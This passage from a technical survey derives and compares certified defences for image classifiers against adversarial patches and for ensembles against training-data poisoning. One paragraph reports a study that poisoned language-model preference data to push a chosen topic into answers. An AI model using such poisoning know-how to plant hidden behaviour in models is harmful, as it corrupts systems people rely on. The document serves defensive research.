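The true label also loses votes to its own window. In the worst case the attacker removes all its votes under the patch, and the window then deletes the fullest stretch of what remains. Let M be the number of clean votes for the true label in that stretch. Masking gives a top-1 certificate if

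a(y₀) > a(y) + M for every patch region P and every rival y.

This has the same form as the per-region rule, with M in place of Δ. A window holds at most Δ copies, so M is never larger than Δ, and every image that the plain rule certifies for first place also passes the masked rule. Masking helps most when the true label's votes are scattered among other votes. The result is consistent with the proof that the plain rule is exact, because that proof concerns a classifier that counts every vote, which PatchGuard does not.

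When Zhou and colleagues ran both versions with the same transformer as the voter, masking raised top-1 certified accuracy on ImageNet from 46.1% to 48.1% for the 1% patch, from 41.0% to 43.5% for the 2% patch, and from 37.0% to 40.0% for the 3% patch. Clean accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.4%, 68.9% and 68.5% as the window grew with the patch, because the windows also delete votes when no patch is present. The loss was larger on GTSRB traffic signs, where masking for a 35-pixel patch reduced clean accuracy from 73.0% to 68.9% and raised certified accuracy by only 1.4 points, to 31.5%. Masking added little running time to a column-ablation defence, which Xiang and colleagues measured at 404 milliseconds per image with masking and 388 without.

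PatchGuard's best-known results come from a version built on BagNet. Against a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet picture, this version certified 26.0% of images, while Clipped BagNet certified 7.1%. Most of the improvement came from the training method. Xiang and colleagues trained their network with the window containing the most evidence for the true label masked, which imitates the certificate's worst case. With ordinary training, the same defence certified 13.3%.

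Masking also reduces the top-k problem but does not remove it. For 16-pixel patches on ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues found that it lowered the mean smallest k from 333 to 199, and it certified the marmot photograph for k = 7 at 48 pixels. But the test assumes that every rival can reach its bound of a(y) at once, although a rival reaches that bound only if the attacker puts enough votes for it under the patch for the window to be placed there. Masking also leaves the limit of 94 pixels unchanged. When Δ is at least 112, a patch at the edge of the image leaves at most 112 neighbouring clean copies. One window covers them all, so the true label's guaranteed total is zero and every rival passes. In the experiments with masking, the median image reached k = 1,000 at 80 pixels, and every image reached it by 96.

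Salman and colleagues raise a different objection. They call PatchGuard's guarantees brittle because the defender must choose the window size in advance, and a model set up for one patch size certifies nothing against a larger patch. Their comparison on ImageNet gives these certified accuracies, in percent:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard, window for a 1% patch | 55.1 | 32.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
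| PatchGuard, window for a 2% patch | 54.6 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
| PatchGuard, window for a 3% patch | 54.1 | 19.7 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| Smoothed vision transformer | 69.3 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 34.3 |

A plain vote does not have this weakness, because its prediction does not depend on the assumed patch size, which is used only to compute the certificate.

The objection is fair, but the problem need not be as bad as the table suggests. The zeros arise because this version of PatchGuard adds up scores that have no upper limit. If a patch extends past the window, even one surviving output can give the wrong label an arbitrarily large score. With ordinary votes, each surviving copy adds at most one vote, so the certificate would weaken gradually. The repeated figures for smaller patches are also too low. Xiang and colleagues give a tighter analysis for patches smaller than the window. On ImageNette, a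 ten-class subset of ImageNet, it certified 87.1% of images against a 1% patch using a window meant for 3%, compared with 83.0% for the basic analysis.

A cautious defender can therefore choose a window that is too large. On ImageNette, moving from a window for a 1% patch to one for a 4.5% patch reduced certified accuracy against the 1% patch from 89.0% to 86.0%, and clean accuracy from 95.2% to 94.6%. The loss was larger on CIFAR-10, where preparing for an 8 × 8 patch when the real one was 2 × 2 reduced certified accuracy from 63.8% to 52.8%.

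### Combining three kinds of ablation

MajorCert (Zhou et al., 2023) applies pairwise bounds to three classifiers at once, one based on column ablation, one on row ablation (which keeps a horizontal band of the image), and one on block ablation. Each classifier collects its own votes and returns one label, and the final prediction is the label that most of the three return.

The certifier goes through the patch regions one by one. For each region and each classifier, it lists the labels that the classifier might return under attack. The list holds the label c that the classifier returns now, together with every label y for which

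a(c) < a(y) + Δ + t,

where Δ is the budget for that kind of ablation, and t is 1 if y has the smaller index, and so wins a tie, and 0 otherwise. These are the labels for which the per-region rule fails. The certifier then forms every combination of one label from each list and works out the final prediction for each. If the original prediction wins in every combination, for every patch region, the image has a top-1 certificate. This is sound because any attack must produce one of the combinations.

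Suppose the lists at some position are {c₁, c₂} for rows, {c₂} for columns and {c₂, c₃} for blocks. In three of the four possible combinations, c₂ has a majority. The fourth is c₁, c₂, c₃, a three-way tie that goes to c₁ because it has the smallest index, so the image gets no certificate. If the block list were {c₂} alone, c₂ would win both remaining combinations and this position would pass.

The enumeration stays small because it runs over three labels rather than the individual votes behind them. On CIFAR-10, each list has at most ten labels, so there are at most 10³ = 1,000 combinations per patch region. Block ablation alone has about 5 × 10¹⁴ vote allocations per region for a 5 × 5 patch. The pairwise bounds reduce all those allocations to a short list.

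With three classifiers, the condition is nearly equivalent to requiring that, at every patch position, at least two of them have only the predicted label on their lists. If two classifiers could each return another label, some combination would give the predicted label at most one of the three votes, and it could win only through a favourable tie. The two classifiers that meet the requirement may differ between positions, so MajorCert can certify an image that none of the three could certify alone. For example, a patch near the top edge might be able to change only the row classifier's label, and a patch in the middle only the column classifier's.

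MajorCert's lists can be slightly too long because they include labels that could overtake the classifier's current choice but would still lose to a third label with more clean votes. This makes the certificate slightly conservative, but it remains sound.

Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 using the same kind of voter throughout. For derandomized smoothing and PatchGuard, the table shows results for the kind of ablation that gave PatchGuard its highest certified accuracy at each patch size. All figures are percentages.

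| Defence | Clean, 2 × 2 patch | Certified, 2 × 2 patch | Clean, 5 × 5 patch | Certified, 5 × 5 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derandomized smoothing | 86.6 | 69.6 | 84.2 | 57.1 |
| PatchGuard | 87.3 | 69.7 | 84.5 | 57.2 |
| MajorCert | 88.1 | 71.1 | 88.1 | 57.8 |

Zhou and colleagues describe MajorCert's gain in certified accuracy over derandomized smoothing as 11 times PatchGuard's. The ratio is large mainly because PatchGuard gained only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for MajorCert, averaged over the two patch sizes. Xiang and colleagues had themselves reported 57.7% for PatchGuard against 5 × 5 patches, which leaves MajorCert ahead by 0.1 points. Clean accuracy improves more, by 3.6 points for the larger patch. To achieve these results, MajorCert needs 1,088 network passes per image (32 row copies, 32 column copies and 1,024 block copies), whereas column ablation alone needs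 32.

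## Finding the attacker's least cost of displacing the true label

For top-k certificates, the pairwise test is too strict because it lets the attacker count the same votes toward every rival. Zhou and colleagues corrected this in 2025 with a certifier called CostCert, which computes the fewest votes the attacker would need to lift enough rivals at once and compares that total with the attack budget. They call this minimum the smallest tie cost because ties count against the true label, so a rival only has to draw level. Computing it takes one sorted list of clean votes per patch region. Under the free-vote assumption, this gives the same answer as checking every vote allocation.

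### From clean votes to a cost

A certifier can rank the labels by their clean votes, which no attack inside the region can change. The final totals are known only as ranges. Against a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet, for example, a label with 20 clean votes could finish with anything from 20 to 70. Zhou and colleagues point out that such ranges overlap and so give no single order. The rivals just below the true label in the clean-vote ranking are the easiest for the attacker to lift above it.

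For each patch region P, the certifier does the following:

1. Count the clean vote a(y) of every label y.
2. Let n be the number of labels with at least a(y₀) clean votes, including the true label y₀ itself. The other n − 1 are rivals that are level or ahead without any of the attacker's votes.
3. If n − 1 ≥ k, the true label is already outside the top k, and the cost is zero.
4. Otherwise the attacker needs r = k − n + 1 more rivals. Take the r strongest rivals below the true label, y₁ to y_r, and add up their shortfalls.

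The smallest tie cost in step 4 is

C_k(P) = [a(y₀) − a(y₁)] + … + [a(y₀) − a(y_r)] = r × a(y₀) − [a(y₁) + … + a(y_r)].

The image has a top-k certificate if C_k(P) > Δ for every patch region P.

For example, suppose the true label of an ImageNet photograph has 110 votes and its rivals have 65, 20, 15 and 14. A 32-pixel patch reaches 50 copies, all of which voted for the true label. The true label then has 60 clean votes at this position, and the rivals' counts are unchanged. One rival is already ahead, so n = 2.

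| k | Rivals still to lift | Smallest tie cost | Passes at this position (Δ = 50)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 60 − 20 = 40 | no |
| 3 | 2 | 40 + (60 − 15) = 85 | yes |

The attacker can push the true label to third place but no further. The pairwise test would allow only k = 5, because each of the four rivals could reach 60 votes if it received all 50 of the attacker's votes. In the first row, the cost is zero. The classifier gets this image right by a wide margin, but the attacker can erase the lead just by taking 50 votes from the true label, whichever rivals receive them.

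In the panda example, the clean votes are Panda 6, Dog 4 and Cat 4, and the budget is 3. Raising one rival to Panda's count takes 2 votes, so there is no top-1 certificate. Raising both takes 2 + 2 = 4, which exceeds the budget, so Panda passes for k = 2. This agrees with the list of all four vote allocations, in which Panda always finished second. The same formula covers the other patch positions. If b of the three copies under the patch voted Panda, the clean votes are 9 − b for Panda and 5 + b for Dog and Cat together, so raising both rivals to Panda's count takes 2(9 − b) − (5 + b) = 13 − 3b votes. The minimum is 4, at b = 3, which still exceeds the budget, so Panda has a top-2 certificate for the whole image.

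The certifier does not have to repeat the calculation for each k. Zhou and colleagues' implementation goes down the sorted list, adding one shortfall at a time until the total exceeds Δ. The number of rivals before that point, including those already level or ahead, is how many the attacker can put above the true label at that position. The smallest k it can certify for the image is one more than the highest such number over all positions.

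### Why no attack can succeed for less

Suppose some attack in region P pushes the true label out of the top k. Then at least k rivals finish with at least as many votes as the true label. The attacker cannot take away clean votes, so the true label finishes with at least a(y₀) votes, and so does each of those k rivals. At most n − 1 of them had that many clean votes. The remaining k − n + 1 or more started below a(y₀), and each needed enough extra votes to cover its shortfall. The attacker therefore needed at least C_k(P) extra votes, the smallest total shortfall for any k − n + 1 such rivals. The test is sound because the attacker does not have enough votes when C_k(P) is greater than Δ.

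Zhou and colleagues also prove that CostCert certifies every image that the pairwise test certifies. An image passes the pairwise test when fewer than k rivals trail the true label by Δ votes or less, counting those already ahead. Any k rivals must then include one that trails by more than Δ. Lifting that rival alone would exceed the budget, so the smallest tie cost exceeds it too. CostCert also certifies some images that fail the pairwise test, as in the panda example.

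### Why the test is exact under the free-vote assumption

Zhou and colleagues' theorems do not include the converse of soundness, which is that some vote allocation succeeds whenever the test fails, but it can be derived in a few lines. If a region reaches exactly Δ copies and its smallest tie cost is at most Δ, the attacker can give each of the k − n + 1 chosen rivals exactly its shortfall, which brings them all level with the true label. Any votes left over go to one of the rivals. With the n − 1 rivals that were already level or ahead, this makes k rivals with at least as many votes as the true label, so the true label drops out of the top k. If the cost is zero, k rivals are already level or ahead, and the attacker can give all Δ votes to any of them.

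Under the free-vote assumption, an attack is possible if and only if the test fails at some position. This holds for Levine and Feizi's column ablation, in which a patch at any position affects exactly Δ copies. For a plain vote and any k, no sound certifier that uses only the votes can certify more images than CostCert.

When the defender skips bands, the test stays exact only if the certifier compares each cost with the number of copies reached at that position, as with the per-region rule. For example, if the defender uses every tenth band, a 23-pixel patch reaches five bands at some positions and four at most of the others. If the smallest tie cost is 5 at a position where the patch reaches four bands, the attacker is one vote short, but a certifier that compared the cost with the maximum of five would deny the certificate.

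If the tie-breaking rule is known, the calculation changes only slightly. Levine and Feizi's classifier breaks ties in favour of the label with the smaller index, so a rival with a larger index than the true label must finish one vote ahead, which raises its shortfall by one. The certifier sorts the rivals by these adjusted shortfalls and proceeds as before.

The calculation depends on each copy casting at most one vote. Levine and Feizi's original rule allowed several votes per copy. Under that rule, an attacker who controlled three copies in the panda example could make each of them vote for both Dog and Cat. Dog and Cat would then finish with 7 votes each against Panda's 6, even though the smallest tie cost is 4 and the budget is only 3, so CostCert would be unsound.

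The remaining pessimism comes from the free-vote assumption. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) say that all existing certified defences against patches share this kind of pessimism, including their own HiCert, which warns of patches instead of outvoting them.

### A unanimous image and a 96-pixel patch

The pairwise test fails on every ImageNet image once the patch reaches 94 pixels, but CostCert does not have this limit. When all 224 copies vote for the true label, a 96-pixel patch leaves that label with 110 clean votes and every rival with none. Raising one rival to match it takes 110 of the attacker's 114 votes, and raising two would take 220, so CostCert certifies k = 2. Zhou and colleagues found 2,365 such unanimous photographs, just under 5% of the ImageNet validation set.

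For a unanimous image, the guarantee weakens gradually as the patch grows. The attacker can lift Δ/(224 − Δ) rivals, rounded down, and the smallest certifiable k is one more than that. This k stays at 2 up to a patch width of 131 pixels and becomes 3 at 132. At 192 pixels, the patch covers almost three quarters of the image and the true label keeps only 14 clean votes. The attacker can then lift 15 rivals, so k is 16. At 206 pixels, the patch reaches every copy and no guarantee remains.

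For the marmot photograph, a more ordinary case, CostCert certified k = 1 against a 16-pixel patch, k = 4 at 48 pixels and k = 11 at 80 pixels. At 80 pixels, the plain pairwise test and PatchGuard's masked version both gave k = 1,000.

### Running time

Sorting 1,000 labels takes about 10,000 comparisons, so the whole calculation takes about two million comparisons per ImageNet image with 193 horizontal patch positions. Much of this sorting is avoidable because at most 224 labels can have votes, and labels without clean votes all have the same shortfall, so they don't need to be sorted.

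Zhou and colleagues report 1,048 seconds for the whole ImageNet validation set, but this time covers only the analysis of recorded votes. A defender can reuse the votes to compute certificates for several patch sizes and every k without rerunning the model.

### What the experiments found

Zhou and colleagues compared the plain pairwise test, PatchGuard with its masking, and CostCert on ImageNet, GTSRB and CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs). They resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels and, for each dataset, fine-tuned the same type of vision transformer to cast the votes.

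CostCert and the plain pairwise test used the same votes from the same classifier, so any difference between their results comes from how they count those votes. The table gives the results, in percent, for a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet. It lists PatchGuard's clean accuracies separately because masking changes them.

| k | Clean accuracy, plain vote | Certified, pairwise test | Certified, CostCert | Clean accuracy, masked PatchGuard | Certified, masked PatchGuard |
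|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3 | 41.0 | 41.0 | 68.9 | 43.5 |
| 2 | 80.2 | 47.2 | 52.8 | 78.4 | 52.5 |
| 3 | 84.2 | 49.8 | 59.4 | 82.0 | 57.1 |
| 4 | 86.3 | 51.2 | 63.6 | 84.0 | 60.0 |
| 5 | 87.7 | 52.1 | 66.4 | 85.1 | 62.2 |

At k = 5, better counting alone raises certified accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. CostCert's certified accuracy is still 21.3 points below the clean accuracy of the same classifier. Because the test is exact, at least one vote allocation pushes the true label out of the top five for each image in that gap. Closing the gap would take a better voter, a different voting rule or an analysis of the network itself.

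The pattern was similar on the other datasets. The next table shows top-5 certified accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset and patch width | Pairwise test | Masked PatchGuard | CostCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 23 pixels | 58.5 | 66.5 | 69.6 |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels | 52.1 | 62.2 | 66.4 |
| ImageNet, 39 pixels | 47.2 | 58.3 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 14 pixels | 68.1 | 74.0 | 75.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 35 pixels | 53.3 | 63.9 | 68.4 |
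| GTSRB, 14 pixels | 70.4 | 75.2 | 79.4 |
| GTSRB, 35 pixels | 48.1 | 58.4 | 66.8 |

CostCert's advantage grows with patch size. When the patch widened from 23 to 39 pixels on ImageNet, the pairwise test lost 11.3 points, masked PatchGuard lost 8.2 and CostCert lost 5.6. The budget inflation in the two pairwise tests grows with Δ.

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues increased the patch width from 16 to 112 pixels in steps of 16 and measured top-5 and top-10 certified accuracy. CostCert's certified accuracy fell almost linearly as the patch widened. At 96 pixels it certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of images, depending on the dataset and k, while both versions of the pairwise test certified none.

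The code for the earlier top-k certifiers was not public, so Zhou and colleagues wrote their own versions. This matters little for the plain pairwise test, which is a single inequality and can never certify an image that CostCert cannot. Masked PatchGuard is more complicated, and an independent implementation would be a useful check, but there is no sign that Zhou and colleagues weakened it. Their version certified 62.2% of ImageNet images for k = 5 against a 32-pixel patch, compared with 52.9% in the original PatchGuard results, which used an older type of network. In its published results, Clipped BagNet certified 10.0% in the same setting.

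### First place

For k = 1, the smallest tie cost is the vote gap between the true label and its strongest rival, or zero if a rival already has at least as many votes. The test is then the same as the per-region rule, so CostCert does not improve on that rule for first place.

Masked PatchGuard, which ranks the labels by different vote totals, is ahead there by 0.4 to 3.0 points, depending on the dataset and patch size. It loses this lead at k = 2, where the two methods tie on ImageNet for the 23-pixel patch and CostCert is ahead in every other setting.

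Zhou and colleagues suggest applying CostCert to PatchGuard's masked votes but leave the evaluation to future work. The present formula would need to change because PatchGuard can delete different votes as the attacker adds more. The cost of raising a rival label above the true one would then no longer be a simple difference between two clean votes.

Masking defences are a stronger option for a defender who needs only one label. Zhou and colleagues report that, in their MRCert experiments, the earlier masking defence PatchCURE certified the true label in first place for 53.4% of ImageNet images against 32-pixel patches, with a clean accuracy of 81.4%. The three voting defences they list certified between 38.3% and 41.4%. PatchCURE's top-1 figure is also slightly higher than CostCert's 52.8% for k = 2, even though a top-1 guarantee is stronger than a top-2 guarantee.

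The difference can be larger on traffic signs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that PatchCleanser, an earlier masking defence, certified first place for 60.0% of GTSRB images against patches covering 2.4% of the image. CostCert certified 30.1% for first place at that patch size and 56.3% for the top three. PatchCleanser used a ResNet-50 trained with masked images. With ordinary training it certified only 4.8%, so the masked training accounts for nearly all of the result. The experiment used 2,000 of the 12,630 test images and trained each setting once. PatchCleanser needed 666 passes through the network per image, compared with 224 for column ablation.

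These masking defences do not replace CostCert for longer lists. A first-place certificate also guarantees a place in the top five, but on ImageNet PatchCURE certifies first place for 53.4% of images, while CostCert certifies a top-five place for 66.4%. CostCert also objects that masking defences usually need the patch's shape and size before they can build their masks.

Later research has focused on masking and on keeping the true label in first place. HiCert and MRCert, both from the group behind CostCert, do not build on the least-cost calculation.

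### What a top-5 or top-10 guarantee is worth

A top-k guarantee is useful when someone looks at the whole list. In *Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-K Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2022) name online machine-learning services, recommender systems and web searches as applications that return several answers. For example, a shopper who photographs a product can pick the right item from five suggestions. The guarantee doesn't help when a vehicle acts only on the first label for a road sign, because the correct label may be lower in the top five.

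Even for the shopper, a top-5 certificate guarantees only that the correct answer stays among the five suggestions. The attacker may still choose what appears above it. In Zhou and colleagues' examples, an attack might move counterfeit goods to the top of the list, or toxic plants in an app that identifies medicinal herbs.

For large k and large patches, an image can receive a top-k certificate even when the true label has very little support. Take a 96-pixel patch on ImageNet, which leaves 110 clean votes, and suppose that at every patch position 13 go to the true label and 97 to a single rival. That rival is already ahead, so to push the true label out of the top ten, the attacker must raise nine more labels from zero to 13 votes each. This takes 9 × 13 = 117 votes, three more than the attacker's budget, so the image has a top-10 certificate even though most of the clean votes go to a wrong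 label. This helps explain how CostCert can certify so many images at a patch size where no vote-based top-1 certificate is possible.

How useful a given k is also depends on the number of labels. Ten labels are 1% of ImageNet's 1,000 but almost a quarter of GTSRB's 43, so a top-10 guarantee is much less informative for a traffic sign than for an ImageNet photograph.

Some images have more than one correct label. For these, Zhou and colleagues propose running the same test for each correct label in turn. If every correct label passes for the same k, they all stay on the list under any permitted attack. Zhou and colleagues did not test this extension.

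### One patch of a known maximum size

Zhou and colleagues evaluated CostCert only against a single square patch. Because only the patch's width matters under column ablation, a certificate for a 32-pixel square also covers a 32-pixel-wide strip running the full height of the image. It does not cover a patch 100 pixels wide and 10 high, which has a slightly smaller area than the square but reaches 118 copies instead of 50.

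The formula would also work for two patches. The certifier would treat each pair of positions as one region, remove every copy that either patch reaches, and compare the smallest tie cost with the number of copies removed. An ImageNet image has about 18,700 pairs of horizontal positions for 32-pixel patches, 97 times the number of single positions. At the speed Zhou and colleagues measured, checking every pair would take about two seconds per image. The bigger problem is that two patches can reach up to 100 of the 224 copies, which means far fewer images would pass.

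The defender must still choose the maximum size and number of patches in advance. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), which proposes a defence against multiple patches, criticises derandomized smoothing's guarantees for relying on assumptions about patch size and placement that do not always hold. Its example is medical imaging, where artefacts may be irregular, overlap or appear in several places. The criticism about size also applies to CostCert. Placement is a problem only when there are several patches, because a certificate covers every position of a single patch.

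## Dynamic programming when the attacker chooses which voters to corrupt

The least-cost calculation starts from clean votes, which a patch at a given position cannot reach. A partition ensemble has no such fixed set, because the attacker chooses which models to corrupt. For a plain vote, the certificate still needs only a subtraction and a division. The problem is harder when the attacker must raise two rivals' vote counts at once and divide the corrupted votes between them. Dynamic programming can solve it by building the answer from stored answers to smaller problems.

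### The half-gap certificate

Let v(y) be the number of models that vote for label y before the attack, and let y₀ be the label with the most votes. The vote gap g(y) between y₀ and a rival y is v(y₀) − v(y), plus 1 if the tie-breaking rule favours y₀ over y. The rival finishes ahead of y₀ if the attack reduces this gap to zero or below.

One corrupted model can lower a gap by at most 2, by switching its vote from y₀ to the rival, so r corrupted models can lower it by at most 2r. The prediction is therefore safe against r corrupted models if

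2r < g(y) for every rival y.

If g is the smallest gap, a successful attack must corrupt at least ⌈g/2⌉ models (g/2 rounded up), so the ensemble tolerates ⌈g/2⌉ − 1 corrupted models. Levine and Feizi proved this half-gap certificate for Deep Partition Aggregation, and Hammoudeh and Lowd proved it for Feature Partition Aggregation.

The certificate is exact under the free-vote assumption. If 2r ≥ g for the strongest rival, the attacker can switch ⌈g/2⌉ models from y₀ to that rival, since y₀ always has at least that many voters. The gap then falls to zero or below, and y₀ loses first place.

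The inequality is the same as the global margin rule for patches, with r in place of Δ. That rule was too strict for patches because some copies under a patch may already vote for a rival. An attacker who chooses the voters can avoid those copies, so the rule is exact here.

If the votes of 18 models split 10, 4 and 4, the leader is 6 votes ahead of each rival. An attacker must corrupt three models to bring the leader and one rival level at 7. Ties count against the leader, so the ensemble tolerates two corrupted models.

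With this certificate, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the correct label for at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, nine on CIFAR-10 and 20 on the GTSRB traffic signs. They also built a variant for attackers who can change only labels. It trains each model on all the images but the labels of only one part. An image's part does not depend on its label, so a flipped label affects one model instead of two. This variant certified half of the test images against more than 600 flips on MNIST, more than 300 on CIFAR-10 and 176 on GTSRB.

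An attacker who controls slightly more than half of an ensemble's N models can change its prediction even if all N would otherwise agree, so the number of models limits every guarantee of this kind. The experiments in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* showed this limit on small graph datasets. When the attacker could poison both labels and links, the data were so sparse that they could be split into only about ten parts. The paper's method raised clean accuracy by 15 to 20 percentage points over plain partitioning, but certified almost nothing against even one poisoned label or link.

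Real attacks may do much less damage than the certificate allows for. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) compares a single language model with an ensemble of 20 that votes on each token (a word or piece of a word). The attack poisoned 10% of the preference data (examples of better and worse answers used in training) to push a chosen topic into the model's answers. With Starbucks as the topic, it succeeded 24.3% of the time against the single model and 1.56% of the time against the ensemble, at the less random of two sampling settings. If the poisoned examples were spread over all 20 parts of the training data, the half-gap certificate would guarantee nothing.

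The certificate also assumes that the attacker needs only one change to corrupt each model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate the number of changes needed for each model separately, which leads to a knapsack problem.

### A second round between two labels

A plain vote ignores what a model thinks of any label except its first choice. Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, call this wasteful, because models that vote for a third label add nothing to the gap between the top two. They propose a different way to count the votes of the same trained models:

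1. In the first round, each model votes for its favourite label, and the two labels with the most votes become finalists.
2. In the second round, each model votes for the finalist to which it gives the higher score. The finalist with more of these votes is the prediction.

Ties go to the label with the smaller index in both rounds. The scores come from each network's last layer, which computes one for every label before the network predicts a label. A model whose top prediction is wrong may still rank two other labels correctly, and choosing between two labels is easier than choosing among all of them.

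In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, seven models give three votes to cat, two to dog, one to fox and one to horse. Under a plain vote, corrupting one cat voter can put dog ahead by 3 to 2. In a run-off, the fox and horse voters both prefer cat to dog, so cat wins the second round by 5 to 2, or by 4 to 3 if the attacker corrupts one cat voter. Rezaei and colleagues prove that an attack on this ensemble needs at least two corrupted models under the run-off.

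The extra round also gives the attacker more ways to win. The simplest is to move votes from the predicted label to the other finalist until that finalist wins the second round. The attacker can also eliminate the predicted label in the first round by raising two rivals above it. A less obvious attack replaces the other finalist with a third label that does better against the predicted one. To do this, the attacker may take votes away from the original finalist, which would be pointless under a plain vote.

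### One-rival and two-rival certificates

Rezaei and colleagues reduce all these attacks to two simpler quantities. A one-rival certificate, which they call 1v1, is a number of corrupted models below which one given label cannot overtake another. For a partition ensemble it is the half-gap formula, ⌈g/2⌉, or zero if the rival is already ahead. A two-rival certificate, or 2v1, is a number below which two given rivals cannot both overtake the same label. (Their printed definition requires the label to stay ahead of both rivals, but the proof needs it to stay ahead of only one.)

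Let y₀ now be the label that wins the run-off and f the other finalist. The certifier computes two numbers.

**First round.** To eliminate y₀, the attacker must lift some pair of rivals above it. The certifier takes the smallest two-rival certificate over all pairs:

A = min over pairs y, z of two-rival(y₀; y, z).

**Second round.** For a rival y to win the run-off against y₀, it must first become a finalist and then win the head-to-head vote. If y₀ is still a finalist, y has to overtake f in the first round. The certifier takes the larger of the two requirements for each rival, and then the smallest result over all rivals:

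B = min over rivals y of max{ one-rival(f; y) in first-round votes, one-rival(y₀; y) in head-to-head votes }.

If y is f, the attacker can meet the first requirement without corrupting any models, so this formula covers both the simplest attack and attacks that replace a finalist. No attack that corrupts fewer than min(A, B) models can change the prediction.

This reduction works for any ensemble where both kinds of certificate can be computed. Rezaei and colleagues also apply it to ensembles with overlapping training sets, where one change can affect several models and the two certificates have to be calculated differently.

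### The recursion for two rivals

The two-rival certificate takes more work because the attacker must decide which rival gets each corrupted vote. Let i and j be the gaps from y₀ to the two rivals, with any negative gap set to zero. Rezaei and colleagues go through everything that corrupting one model can do to the two gaps. The useful cases are these:

| Change of one vote | Effect on i | Effect on j |
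|---|---|---|
| From y₀ to the first rival | −2 | −1 |
| From y₀ to the second rival | −1 | −2 |
| From y₀ to any other label | −1 | −1 |
| From another label to the first rival | −1 | 0 |
| From the first rival to the second | +1 | −1 |

The first two changes are at least as good for the attacker as all the others, so the certifier needs to consider only those two. After one of them, the attacker faces the same problem with smaller gaps. Let D(i, j) be the number of corrupted models needed. When both gaps are at least 2, the recursion is

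D(i, j) = 1 + the smaller of D(i − 2, j − 1) and D(i − 1, j − 2).

The base cases are

D(i, j) = ⌈max(i, j)/2⌉ when either gap is 0 or 1.

In a base case, the attacker gives every corrupted vote to the rival with the larger gap. The first of these votes also lowers the other gap by 1, which is the only reduction required for that gap.

For the 18 models that split 10, 4 and 4, both gaps are 6. If the certifier treated each rival separately, it would conclude that three corrupted models might be enough, since ⌈6/2⌉ = 3 for both. The recursion gives a larger number:

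- D(3, 3) = 1 + D(2, 1) = 1 + 1 = 2
- D(4, 2) = 1 + the smaller of D(3, 0) = 2 and D(2, 1) = 1, which is 2
- D(5, 4) = 1 + the smaller of D(4, 2) = 2 and D(3, 3) = 2, which is 3
- D(6, 6) = 1 + D(5, 4) = 4

A direct count gives the same result. After three corruptions, the leader has 7 votes and the two rivals have 11 between them, but they would need 14 for both to tie with the leader. After four, all three labels have 6 votes, and the tie rule puts the leader last. Like the pairwise top-k test for patches, the separate bounds wrongly let the attacker use the same votes for both rivals.

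### A formula in place of the table

Rezaei and colleagues store the values of the recursion in a table. A short derivation, which is not in their paper, shows that the table is unnecessary. For gaps g₁ and g₂, neither of them negative, the number of corrupted models needed is

max(⌈g₁/2⌉, ⌈g₂/2⌉, ⌈(g₁ + g₂)/3⌉).

Suppose the attacker corrupts t models that voted for y₀, and gives x of the votes to the first rival and t − x to the second. The first gap falls by 2x + (t − x) = t + x, and the second by x + 2(t − x) = 2t − x. Both rivals overtake y₀ if

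t + x ≥ g₁ and 2t − x ≥ g₂.

So x must lie between g₁ − t and 2t − g₂, and also between 0 and t. All these limits are whole numbers, so a suitable x exists exactly when no lower limit exceeds an upper one, which means 2t ≥ g₁, 2t ≥ g₂ and 3t ≥ g₁ + g₂. The formula above gives the smallest whole number t that satisfies all three.

The recursion searches over the same two moves and its base cases agree with the formula, so both must give the same value. With gaps of 1 and 5, both give 3. For the 18 models, the formula gives max(3, 3, ⌈12/3⌉) = 4. The third term determines the result here because each corrupted vote lowers the sum of the two gaps by at most 3.

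The formula is also exact under the free-vote assumption if y₀ has at least two first-round votes, because there are then always enough y₀ voters for the attacker to corrupt.

The certifier needs to check only one pair of rivals in the first round. None of the three terms can rise when a gap shrinks, so the pair with the two smallest gaps always gives the minimum. These are the two strongest rivals after accounting for the tie-breaking rule. A is defined as a minimum over all pairs, of which there are 36 for ten labels and 861 for GTSRB's 43. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore give this step's running time as proportional to the square of the number of labels, but finding the two strongest rivals takes a single pass through the labels.

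### More than two rivals

An attacker eliminates a label in the first round of a run-off by pushing it out of the top two. A top-k certificate has to check whether the attacker can push the label below k rivals. The recursion could in principle track all k gaps, but the table would grow very quickly. For N models and two rivals, Rezaei and colleagues use a table with (N + 2)² entries, about 1.4 million for their largest ensemble of 1,200 models. The certifier fills it once and reuses it for every test input. With k rivals, the table would have (N + 2)ᵏ entries. An ensemble of 250 models would need about 64,000 entries for k = 2, 16 million for k = 3 and 10¹² for k = 5. The order of the rivals doesn't matter, which reduces the last figure by a factor of up to 120, but the table would still have more than eight billion entries.

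In the supplement to their paper on Feature Partition Aggregation, Hammoudeh and Lowd give a top-k certificate that avoids the table. It simulates the attack one vote at a time:

1. Find the label in place k + 1, the strongest label outside the top k.
2. Move one vote to it from the label under attack.
3. Repeat until the label under attack leaves the top k.

The ensemble tolerates one corruption fewer than the number of votes moved. For the 18 models with k = 2, the procedure raises the two rivals in turn. The votes go from (10, 4, 4) to (9, 5, 4), (8, 5, 5), (7, 6, 5) and then (6, 6, 6), so the attacker needs four corruptions, as before.

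Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that no other choice of votes does better for the attacker and that the result is tight in the worst case. The running time is linear in the number of models, regardless of k. They also handle the case where a label with no votes is in the top k only because of the tie-breaking rule. The attacker can't take votes from that label, so the procedure takes votes from the leading label instead.

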